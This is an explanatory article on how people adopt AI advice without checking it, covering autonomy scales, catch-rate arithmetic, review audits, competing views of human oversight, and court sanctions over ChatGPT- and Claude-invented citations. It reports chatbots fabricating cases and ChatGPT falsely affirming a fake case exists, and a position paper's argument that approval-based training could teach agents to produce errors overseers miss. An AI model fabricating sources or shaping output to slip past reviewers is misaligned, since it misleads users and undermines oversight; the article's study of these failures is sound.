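# AI advice adopted without review, and how severe its failures can be

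## What counts as AI advice, human review and adoption without review

An *advisory deployment* is a use of artificial intelligence (AI) in which the system's output takes effect only after a person accepts it. For example, a chatbot drafts a legal citation or a scoring model rates a loan applicant, and a person decides whether to use the result. Courts, regulators and companies often rely on that person to stop the system's mistakes. *Adoption without review*, commonly called rubber-stamping, means accepting an output without checking it against anything independent of it. How often people do this bears on whether the AI systems formally given the most freedom to act are also the ones whose failures do the most harm.

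A federal court in Kansas dealt with a plain example early in 2026. Five lawyers had signed a brief for Lexos Media. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had written a first draft and then used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a shortcut to find appeal-court decisions that suited the facts. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026), he put some of its citations and quotations into the brief without checking them, and the brief went to court with invented material in it. Apparently none of the five had compared the citations with the decisions they were supposed to come from. Judge Robinson held that all five shared the blame. She fined four of them a total of $12,000, and three of those four had signed off without checking, as Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reported. She spared the fifth, Doell, because his supervisors had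 neither expected nor instructed him to check the substance of Seth's work.

*Formal autonomy* is how far a system's design, contract or legal classification allows it to act without a person. ChatGPT had almost none in Kansas, since it could not file anything. *Effective autonomy* is how far a system's outputs take effect without anyone examining them. ChatGPT's effective autonomy was close to total for the invented citations.

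### Levels of autonomy on paper

Formal classifications mostly grade a system by the point at which a person is involved. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for classifying AI systems in 2022. The framework's text, OECD (2024), has four levels of "action autonomy", a typology that originated in aviation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, repeats the four levels almost unchanged. Annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, label entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Their scale, defined in the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, has three levels, with level 1 the most autonomous.

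| OECD level | What has to happen before the output takes effect | Nearest CSET level |
|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy ("human support") | The system cannot act; a person uses or disregards its output at will | 3 |
| Low-action autonomy ("human in the loop") | The system acts if the person agrees | 3 |
| Medium-action autonomy ("human on the loop") | The system acts unless the person vetoes | 2 |
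| High-action autonomy ("human out of the loop") | The system acts without human involvement | 1 |

The top two rows are advisory deployments, where nothing happens if the person does nothing. The line below them marks where the default changes and the output goes through even if the person does nothing.

Both scales specify where the person sits in the process, but not what the person does there. CSET comes closest, since its level 3 requires a human who "actively chooses to proceed with the AI's direction", but a click or a signature meets that condition, as did Seth's choice to paste in the citations. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the OECD levels to recorded incidents and counted a human as in the loop where a person "approved or executed" the output case by case before it took effect. Its codebook adds that an organisation is in the loop only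 where a person reviews each case, but it sets no standard for how thorough that review has to be. A stricter rule would be hard to apply to news reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts incidents by the role people actually held at the moment of failure, found that incident reports rarely contain enough detail for a finer classification.

Even the formal level can be hard to settle. The OECD framework rates a credit-scoring system as "low autonomy", while the launch slides, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate credit scoring as "medium", with a human on the loop. The most likely explanation is that the level depends on how a bank uses the software. One bank may have a clerk approve every loan while another lets the score decide unless a clerk objects, and both can use the same model. The OECD also asked volunteers to classify seven example systems.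 The 151 complete responses showed an average consistency of only 56% on a system's level of autonomy and 58% on the degree of human involvement, with three possible answers to each question, compared with 85% on whether the data could identify a person. The slides rate text generation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as "low autonomy" because a person has to act to use the text. The same is true of nearly every chatbot answer, including the ones Seth copied.

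Some measures are meant to capture behaviour. *Defining AI Agents* includes a "human intervention rate", which is how often a supervisor must step in by manual approval, rollback or another corrective measure. Because manual approval counts as an intervention, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it would score as highly involved.

### What a signature can mean

A lawyer who signs an AI-written draft because it reads well has agreed without checking, even if the draft is entirely correct. Checking would mean opening each cited decision and finding the quoted words there before signing. The signature is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the lawyer checked.

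A person has reviewed AI output only if they compared it with something independent of it; reading it is not enough. Seth's co-signers could have read the whole brief and still have adopted its citations without review, because nothing inside a brief proves that a cited case exists. Asking the chatbot to correct its own output does not count as review either. A court order reposted under the title *Instead, Claude just made up more stuff* concerns a lawyer named Wilkins, who had a law clerk review a draft by Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. The clerk found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and left it to correct them, but Claude's second version contained more inventions. Wilkins filed that version without review; the clerk's check, though proper, had covered only the first draft.

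A reviewer can also check AI advice and still miss the error. They may confirm that a cited case exists without checking the quotation from it, or study a scan and agree with a wrong reading of it. These reviewers need better evidence or more skill, while people who skip the check need a reason to do it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, can lead people to skip the check or to miss the error when they do check.

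Other reviewers see the error, or could see it, but have no power to act on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, include this in what they call "fictional human oversight", where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives for independent judgement. Doell's position in Kansas was close to this, though a junior signer could presumably have raised an alarm if he had looked. The paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, so it cannot establish how common the problem is. It also groups together deficits that have different effects. A reviewer without time never gets to the output, one without evidence reads it but cannot judge it, and one without authority can judge it correctly but cannot stop it.

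### How many wrong outputs pass

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a system produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong, which makes N·e wrong outputs. People examine a share v of all outputs, the *review rate*. If their choice of what to examine has nothing to do with whether it is wrong, they examine N·e·v of the wrong ones. Among those they recognise a share d, the *detection rate*, and stop N·e·v·d outputs in all. The rest pass:

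wrong outputs that pass = N·e − N·e·v·d = N·e·(1 − v·d)

The product v·d is the *catch rate*, the share of all wrong outputs that the human check stops. For example, two offices might each receive 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and have reviewers who are equally good at spotting an error once they look.

| | Office that examines most outputs | Office that examines few |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate (v) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
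| Detection rate (d) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Catch rate (v·d) | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Wrong outputs stopped, of 200 | 144 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 56 | 184 |
| Acceptance rate, if nobody rejects a correct output | 98.56% | 99.84% |

Both offices run the same system at the same formal level, with a human in the loop, but a tenth of the outputs take effect without review in the first office and nine tenths in the second. More than three times as many errors get through in the second office. More accurate reviewers would hardly help there. Even with perfect detection, they would stop only 20 errors instead of 16, because the catch rate cannot exceed the share of wrong outputs that someone reviews.

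The formula holds only if reviewers can stop every error they recognise. If they can stop only a share p of those errors, the catch rate falls to v·d·p. When p is one half, the diligent office stops 72 errors and lets 128 pass, even though its staff read and notice as much as before.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The *acceptance rate* is the share of all outputs, right and wrong, that people accept. A high rate does not by itself show that review is careless, though critics of rubber-stamping often point to rates near 100%, and this is the easiest figure for an organisation to pull from its logs. In the example, the careful office accepts 98.56% of outputs and the careless one 99.84%, a gap of little more than one percentage point. If nobody rejects correct outputs, the acceptance rate equals 1 − e·v·d, so with 2% errors it cannot fall below 98% however hard people work.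 Kasneci and Kasneci also say that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality, and that the two should not be conflated.

Even an exact acceptance rate does not show how many errors pass, because it depends only on the product of the error rate and the catch rate. A rate of 99.84% fits the careless office, where 184 errors pass. It also fits an office where the system is wrong about 0.22% of the time and reviewers catch 72% of the errors, stopping 16 of about 22 and letting about 6 pass.

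Real reviewers also reject some correct advice, which makes the acceptance rate even harder to interpret. Suppose the careful office wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs it examines. It now rejects 441 correct outputs along with the 144 wrong ones, so about three in four of its rejections are mistaken, and its acceptance rate drops to 94.15%. An office where staff reject one output in twenty at random, without reading any, accepts 95% and stops about 10 of the 200 errors. An auditor who had only the two acceptance rates would think the offices were nearly the same. An *override*, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is therefore weak evidence of good review until someone establishes whether the override was right.

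### Planted errors and later audits

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A tester can slip *planted errors*, or deliberate mistakes, into the ordinary flow of work and count how many the reviewers stop. This estimates the catch rate directly, even if no one knows how often the system errs on its own. Fifty planted errors would be enough to tell the two offices apart, because on average the careful one would stop 36 and the careless one 4. The estimate would still be rough, since 36 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 84%. If the tester also records which items the reviewers checked against their sources, the catch rate can be split into a review rate and a detection rate. Management can then tell whether errors get through because staff don't check or because they check and miss them.

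Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring the detection rate of "seeded review errors" and the mean review time per case, and running periodic blind challenge sets. Review time is mainly useful for identifying files that nobody read, such as a forty-page file reviewed in four seconds. Forty minutes on the same file shows only that it was open, so the reviewer may still not have read it.

Planting errors to test reviewers also has weaknesses. The errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because crude ones will inflate the catch rate. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts. Someone must also withdraw any errors the reviewers miss before they take effect. This is easy with a practice brief, but failing to do it with a drug dose could harm a patient.

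A later audit avoids these problems by using real errors. Independent examiners check samples of accepted and rejected outputs against primary evidence and count the wrong ones. The catch rate is the number of wrong outputs rejected divided by all wrong outputs, accepted and rejected. Errors are rare among accepted outputs, at about 0.6% in the careful office and 1.8% in the careless one. A sample of 500 accepted outputs would therefore contain roughly three errors in the careful office and nine in the careless one, and chance alone can change such small numbers considerably. An audit also comes after the harm has occurred. In addition, the examiners need to know the correct answer, which may never be available. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because of a score does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

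### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Multiplying the review rate by the detection rate gives the share of errors caught only if reviewers pick outputs without regard to error. Good reviewers try to pick the outputs most likely to be wrong. If an office reviews the most suspicious-looking 10% of its outputs, and these contain half of all the errors, a detection rate of 0.8 means it catches 40% of errors instead of 8%. Selective review can be a reasonable policy when errors look odd, but it can do worse than random sampling when they look normal, as invented citations usually do.

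When time is short, raising one of the two rates also tends to lower the other. An office that doubles its review rate from 0.5 to 1 with the same staff halves the time available for each reviewed item. If detection then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the catch rate stays at 40%, even though staff now review every item.

The formula covers one check, but many outputs go through another. A *downstream check* is a chance to stop a wrong output after the first person has accepted it, such as a pharmacist's review, an appeal or a reading by the other side's lawyer. If it catches half of the errors that reach it, the careful office's 56 errors fall to 28. That calculation again treats the checks as independent, but an error plausible enough to get past one reader may well get past the next. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal described by WisBlawg (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations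 in the opening brief were fabricated. Opposing counsel missed them, and the court discovered them itself. It fined the lawyer who filed the brief $10,000 and declined to award attorney fees to the other side.

Finally, the formula gives every error the same weight. A wrong page number counts as much as the invented police testimony that a New Mexico lawyer filed in a client's murder appeal after ChatGPT had summarised the trial for him, a case reported in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Suppose that 190 of the 200 wrong outputs do one unit of harm each and 10 do a hundred units each. Reviewers who catch 72% of the errors miss 56. If they catch all ten grave errors, the ones they miss do 56 units of harm. If they catch only two of the ten, they miss 48 minor and 8 grave errors, which do 848 units of harm out of a possible 1,190. Either result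 is conceivable, since a grave error may be obvious or may occur in the kind of case that reviewers seldom see. Readers can therefore infer little about *severity*, the harm an incident does, from a catch rate unless someone has measured that rate separately for the most harmful errors.

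## Three views of what the human check is worth

Writers on AI advice disagree about how many errors the human check stops, and about whether anyone can make it stop more. Most lean towards one of three positions. Defenders of the *barrier view* hold that a person who must approve each output limits the harm a system can do. Critics who hold the *rubber-stamp view* answer that when people approve advice without examining it, the system is in effect acting autonomously. On the *selective-deference view*, which grew out of experiments, people follow some advice and reject the rest, and they wrongly reject advice about as often as they wrongly follow it.

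### The person as a barrier

The case for a human in the loop is older than modern AI. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) traces it to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 to help engineers divide tasks between people and machines. Fitts thought judgement "appears to be unique in the human". Later writers on automation concluded that a human operator should keep responsibility for the whole system, however much of the work the machine did.

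In a public office, judgement often means knowing things that the software doesn't. A caseworker may have met the family, and a judge has heard the defendant, but a risk score uses a fixed set of variables and cannot account for other facts. Public agencies use this argument to defend their tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to score calls about possible child neglect, claims that the tool has few if any unintended ill effects because staff are willing to use their own discretion. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, concedes that the software can make mistakes and wants staff to override it where their professional judgement differs. Ben Green, a critic of such assurances, collected both statements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which also records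 the European Commission's claim that human oversight is "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI to safety and fundamental rights.

A person who signs also has something to lose. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on algorithmic decision support in organisations, reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which weakens automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a similar finding and says it matters for judges and other officials in the public eye. But the effect has limits: all five lawyers in the Kansas case were answerable for what they signed, and the invented citations still reached the court.

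Approval also takes time, and delay limits damage even when nobody reads what they approve. An automatic system with a new fault could refuse 10,000 applications overnight. If five clerks have to sign the refusals and each signs 100 a day, only 1,500 have gone out after three days. Someone who notices the fault then can still stop the other 8,500 refusals. This protection disappears if the clerks approve in bulk.

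Most of the hope, however, rests on the person and the system making different mistakes. Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time, while a person working alone would be wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2% of cases. In 8% of cases the system is wrong and the person right, and in 18% the person is wrong and the system right. The result depends on who gives way when they disagree. Let *a* be the share of the 8% in which the person insists on their own answer, and *b* the share of the 18% in which they do:

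final error rate = 10% − 8%·a + 18%·b

| What the person does | a | b | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists only when right | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Insists half the time, right or wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Ignores the system | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Defenders of the barrier view hope for something close to the first row. With these figures, the check helps only if the person is more than 2.25 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. Someone who overrides at random does worse than someone who signs everything. Even the 2% figure depends on the person reaching their own answer. If they read the system's answer first and let it guide them, they start to repeat its mistakes.

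### Signed advice as autonomous action

Wagner examined the argument for a human in the loop and described three settings in which the human seemed to add little. He called this *quasi-automation*, in which an otherwise automatic system includes a person only as a rubber stamp.

Wagner discusses border police, who receive a computer's estimate of which air passengers are likely to be criminals, drawn from booking records and social media. An officer may in theory ignore the tip. But according to the EU border agency Frontex, a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner argues that officers will follow the computer's leads anyway because the police also use the searches to calibrate the software. Facebook's outsourced content moderators had a few seconds for each item and earned very little. One algorithm chose what they saw, and another checked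 their answers for consistency. Wagner also discusses drivers of partly self-driving cars, who need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Such a car is not an advisory deployment, since it keeps going if the driver does nothing, but the driver is short of time in the same way as the guard and the moderator.

The conditions for review were poor in these cases, but Wagner did not measure how many errors got through. His claim that border officers follow the computer's leads is based partly on conversations with people who know the practice.

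Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the operator has little time, has few qualifications, bears heavy liability, gets poor support, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, or has no real authority to change the result and seldom does so. Seldom changing the result is as ambiguous a sign as a high acceptance rate.

Defenders of the barrier view count on liability to make people careful, whereas Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a hint that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame. Which view is right in a given case depends on whether the person could have done the check. A lawyer with a week and a legal database can respond to the threat of a fine by looking up the citations, but a guard with 12 seconds can do little in response to the same threat.

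Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, used the term *moral crumple zone* for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator protects the technical system and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the three companies that had produced the system all blamed the officers. The chief cited sloppy investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, even officers who rejected nine in ten wrong matches would accept about ten false matches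 for every four true ones. The chief's criticism of the investigation had some merit, but he and the vendors had chosen to give the officers the tool, and Green holds that they should answer for it. The crumple zone fits the Kansas case less well. Seth chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked up every case it gave him, so his share of the blame matched his control.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk score in the United States. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

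Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. A rule about solely automated decisions stops applying once an agency adds a nominal human, and some legal exemptions for advisory systems have the same gap. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies that demand "meaningful" oversight defines it. Explanations and training are the usual suggestions, but in studies Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation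 bias without removing it. He sees an underlying mismatch in agencies adopting software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to correct its predictions.

The second objection is that oversight policies make faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it never does. He found a similar defence in Austria, where the public employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics object.

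Whether a weak check does good or harm therefore depends on what the agency would have done without it. The careless office in the earlier example receives 200 wrong outputs and stops 16. If it would have used the system anyway, stopping those 16 is a clear gain. If managers got permission to use the system only by promising human review, the promise led to the other 184 errors, minus those the staff would have made on their own. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion to justify tools, but not how many tools they would have abandoned without that argument.

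He does not want to remove the human either. Under his proposal, an agency would have to produce and publish evidence that its form of oversight works, then win public approval before using the algorithm. Others have since reached similar conclusions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026) examined the aims of this right under the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concluded that it "has failed on all counts". A milder paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2025), accepts that human judgement can help but warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because of poor implementation or a lack of control over the system.

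Those who see the human check as a barrier would reply that organisations can fix poor implementation. Wagner partly agrees. He hopes companies would give their reviewers more time, training and authority if rubber-stamp reviews no longer let them avoid the rules on automated decisions.

### Overseers who get worse with practice

That reply depends on a competent reviewer staying competent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal and often ask the user to approve actions along the way. Each request is formally a small piece of advice, because the agent takes the action only if the user approves it.

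The human check starts to weaken within a single session. To judge a request properly, the user has to understand the action, remember the agent's plan and read a record that grows faster than anyone can follow. Many requests are routine, so the user stops paying close attention and keeps approving, which developers call "approval fatigue". Over months, the user also loses skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a researcher on industrial automation, described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong. In the earlier formula, fatigue lowers the review rate and lost skill lowers the detection rate.

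Mitchell and colleagues add that human checks can weaken through a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate systems on signs of user approval. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary is fluent, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Further training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so the next overseer has even less reason to check. This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness. A system that learned which failures users tend to notice might also produce more of the kind they miss.

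Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that someone using a search engine judges a document, while someone overseeing an agent authorises actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, to which the paper responds that reading them takes the same attention that is running out. A third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, but if the training depends on human approval, it depends on the judgement of the same tired people.

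This is a position paper, and the steps in its argument have unequal support. Research on older forms of automation supports the claimed loss of attention and skill. The evidence for generative AI is newer and less direct. It includes measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential", and they don't report that the same reviewers catch a smaller share of errors over time. They recommend planting errors, and doing this with one group of reviewers for several months would test their main claim.

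### Too little deference as well as too much

Some of Green's evidence does not fit the rubber-stamp view. The London police trusted their software too much, but the American judges freely overruled theirs, whether or not they were right to.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that the first group followed it more. A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.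 The source of the advice made no significant difference to this pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not reproduce the ethnic pattern. They suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had put officials on their guard.

The experiments found no automation bias in the sense that participants did not favour the algorithm over an expert giving the same doubtful advice. Participants could still have trusted both too much. They also had the contrary evidence in front of them, which a busy official might never look at.

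If selective adherence does occur in practice, an average catch rate can hide it. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of undeserved bad ratings for teachers from the majority and 40% for minority teachers, and one such rating in ten concerns a minority teacher. The overall catch rate is 67%, and an auditor who saw only that figure would not know that reviewers were twice as likely to miss an undeserved bad rating when the teacher was from a minority.

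The broadest evidence on over- and under-reliance comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 results. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so nearly all were small-scale advisory deployments. To pool results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

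People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The third row of the earlier table shows the same pattern, where a person who insists at random ends up at 15%, better than their own 20% but worse than the system's 10%. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Showing participants an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference.

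One of the studies they discuss used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. The bird figures support the barrier view more than Vaccaro and colleagues' average does. The AI alone was wrong 27% of the time and the final answers only 10% of the time, so participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (17 of every 27). The hotel figures don't show how many AI errors participants corrected, because participants could have corrected some and introduced others.

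However, results differed so much between experiments that a pooled average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding test, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis by the same team, found a similar pattern. It covered only generative AI and used 1,955 results from 420 papers, an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, though the analysis cannot show that they caused it. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers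 at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The agreement with their earlier result is therefore encouraging, but it is neither independent nor fully verified.

Each side can use these numbers. Defenders of the barrier view would use the bird result to argue for putting people where they know more than the software. Green's mismatch is a problem for them, because if agencies mostly adopt software that predicts better than their staff, those agencies are choosing the conditions in which adding a person lowered performance the most. Defenders could reply that a safety check exists to stop rare disasters. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops a fatal dose may be worth having. These meta-analyses measured average performance, so they can't settle that question.

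Critics of rubber-stamping object that researchers recruit participants to look at each item, which keeps the review rate in experiments close to one, while an official on the five-hundredth approval of the week may not look at all. Laboratory catch rates would then overstate catch rates in offices. Overrides should also become rare in real work, but the American judges are a counterexample. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is, so the three views may each be right about different workplaces.

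### Three questions that separate the views

The views lead to different expectations about whether people catch wrong outputs, what makes checking fail, and whether how severe failures are depends on a system's formal autonomy. Green, Wagner and the experimenters wrote about oversight and did not forecast incident statistics, so the last row of the table is an inference from their arguments.

| Question | Barrier view | Rubber-stamp view | Selective-deference view |
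|---|---|---|---|
| Do people catch wrong outputs? | Often, if they have knowledge of their own and answer for the result | Rarely, especially when many outputs need approval | Some of them, while also rejecting many correct outputs |
| What makes checking fail? | Missing time, information, authority or liability; supplying them restores the check | The task itself, which people do badly and may do worse with practice | Poor judgement about when to trust the advice |
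| Does severity follow formal autonomy? | Yes: systems that need approval do less harm than those that act alone | No: severity follows effective autonomy | Only loosely: it depends on the task, on whom the error affects and on harm that overrides add |

A low catch rate would count against the barrier view but fit both of the others. To tell those two apart, a tester also needs to know how many correct outputs people reject, because rubber-stamping produces hardly any wrong rejections while selective deference produces many. The remedies also differ. Pressing reviewers to override more often might make them more attentive if they are rubber-stamping, but it would do harm if they already override at the wrong moments.

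Experiments could directly test why human review fails. If reviewers given more time and better evidence catch far more planted errors, Green's pessimism is too strong. If the improvement fades after some months, that would support Mitchell and colleagues' view.

Severity is harder to test, because organisations don't choose at random which systems act autonomously. Green notes that policymakers call most strongly for human oversight where the stakes are high, as in criminal justice and child welfare. Advisory systems may therefore appear in serious incidents simply because they advise on high-stakes decisions, even if the people checking them stop most of the errors. A fair test has to compare advisory and autonomous systems on decisions with similar stakes.

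## Are AI-generated citations checked before they are used?

Court filings are a favourable setting for the barrier view. A lawyer with a legal database can usually find out in minutes whether a cited decision exists, and whoever signs the filing is personally responsible for it. The other side's lawyers and the judge can then catch what the signer missed.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not licensed to practise in that court, so he did the research and writing while a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the papers. In his June 2023 sanctions opinion, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel described what each lawyer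 had checked.

The firm's legal database gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit on Mata's claim, then asked for supporting cases, which it made up. Schwartz had only excerpts of these decisions when he quoted them in the filing of 1 March. LoDuca read the filing for flow and large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so he signed it under penalty of perjury without looking at any of the cases.

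On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz unread. Schwartz read it and assumed the decisions were unpublished or hard to get. Castel could not find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. The attached "copies" were more ChatGPT output. Reading them would have been enough to show that something was wrong. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by another man who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

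Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself, either before the first filing or before the affidavit, and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist". He admitted the problem on 25 May, after Castel raised the prospect of sanctions. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

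LoDuca plainly adopted the citations without review, but Schwartz did some checking. He confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in the firm's database. His search for *Varghese* correctly found no such case, which was the evidence he needed, but he explained it away. His own account describes automation bias, though Castel found that he had deliberately avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

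Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. Several later courts also tied the penalty to the lawyer's candour, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and reviewed some of the better-known orders. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how carelessly the lawyer checked the citation or how much harm it did.

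### How many cases courts have found

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a Vaquill report published two days later.

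The total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It has grown by about five cases a day since then, and Charlotin was already adding five or six a day that December, so the count stopped accelerating some time ago. That could reflect the limits of one man's time as much as the behaviour of lawyers, since Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much".

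Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. The people representing themselves were formally the human in the loop, but they were not professional reviewers, and many would not have known that a chatbot can invent a case. Only the entries involving a lawyer are evidence of whether trained reviewers check citations. Those entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

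*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined which lawyers were involved. It took 114 American cases from the database, with orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025, and identified the 129 firms and public offices behind them. Half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. These figures do not establish that small firms check less, although they may well have fewer people to do it. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and her data do not include how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

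Only 34 of her 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them and Westlaw's AI tools in six, so a lawyer who pays for a specialised legal product still has to check its output.

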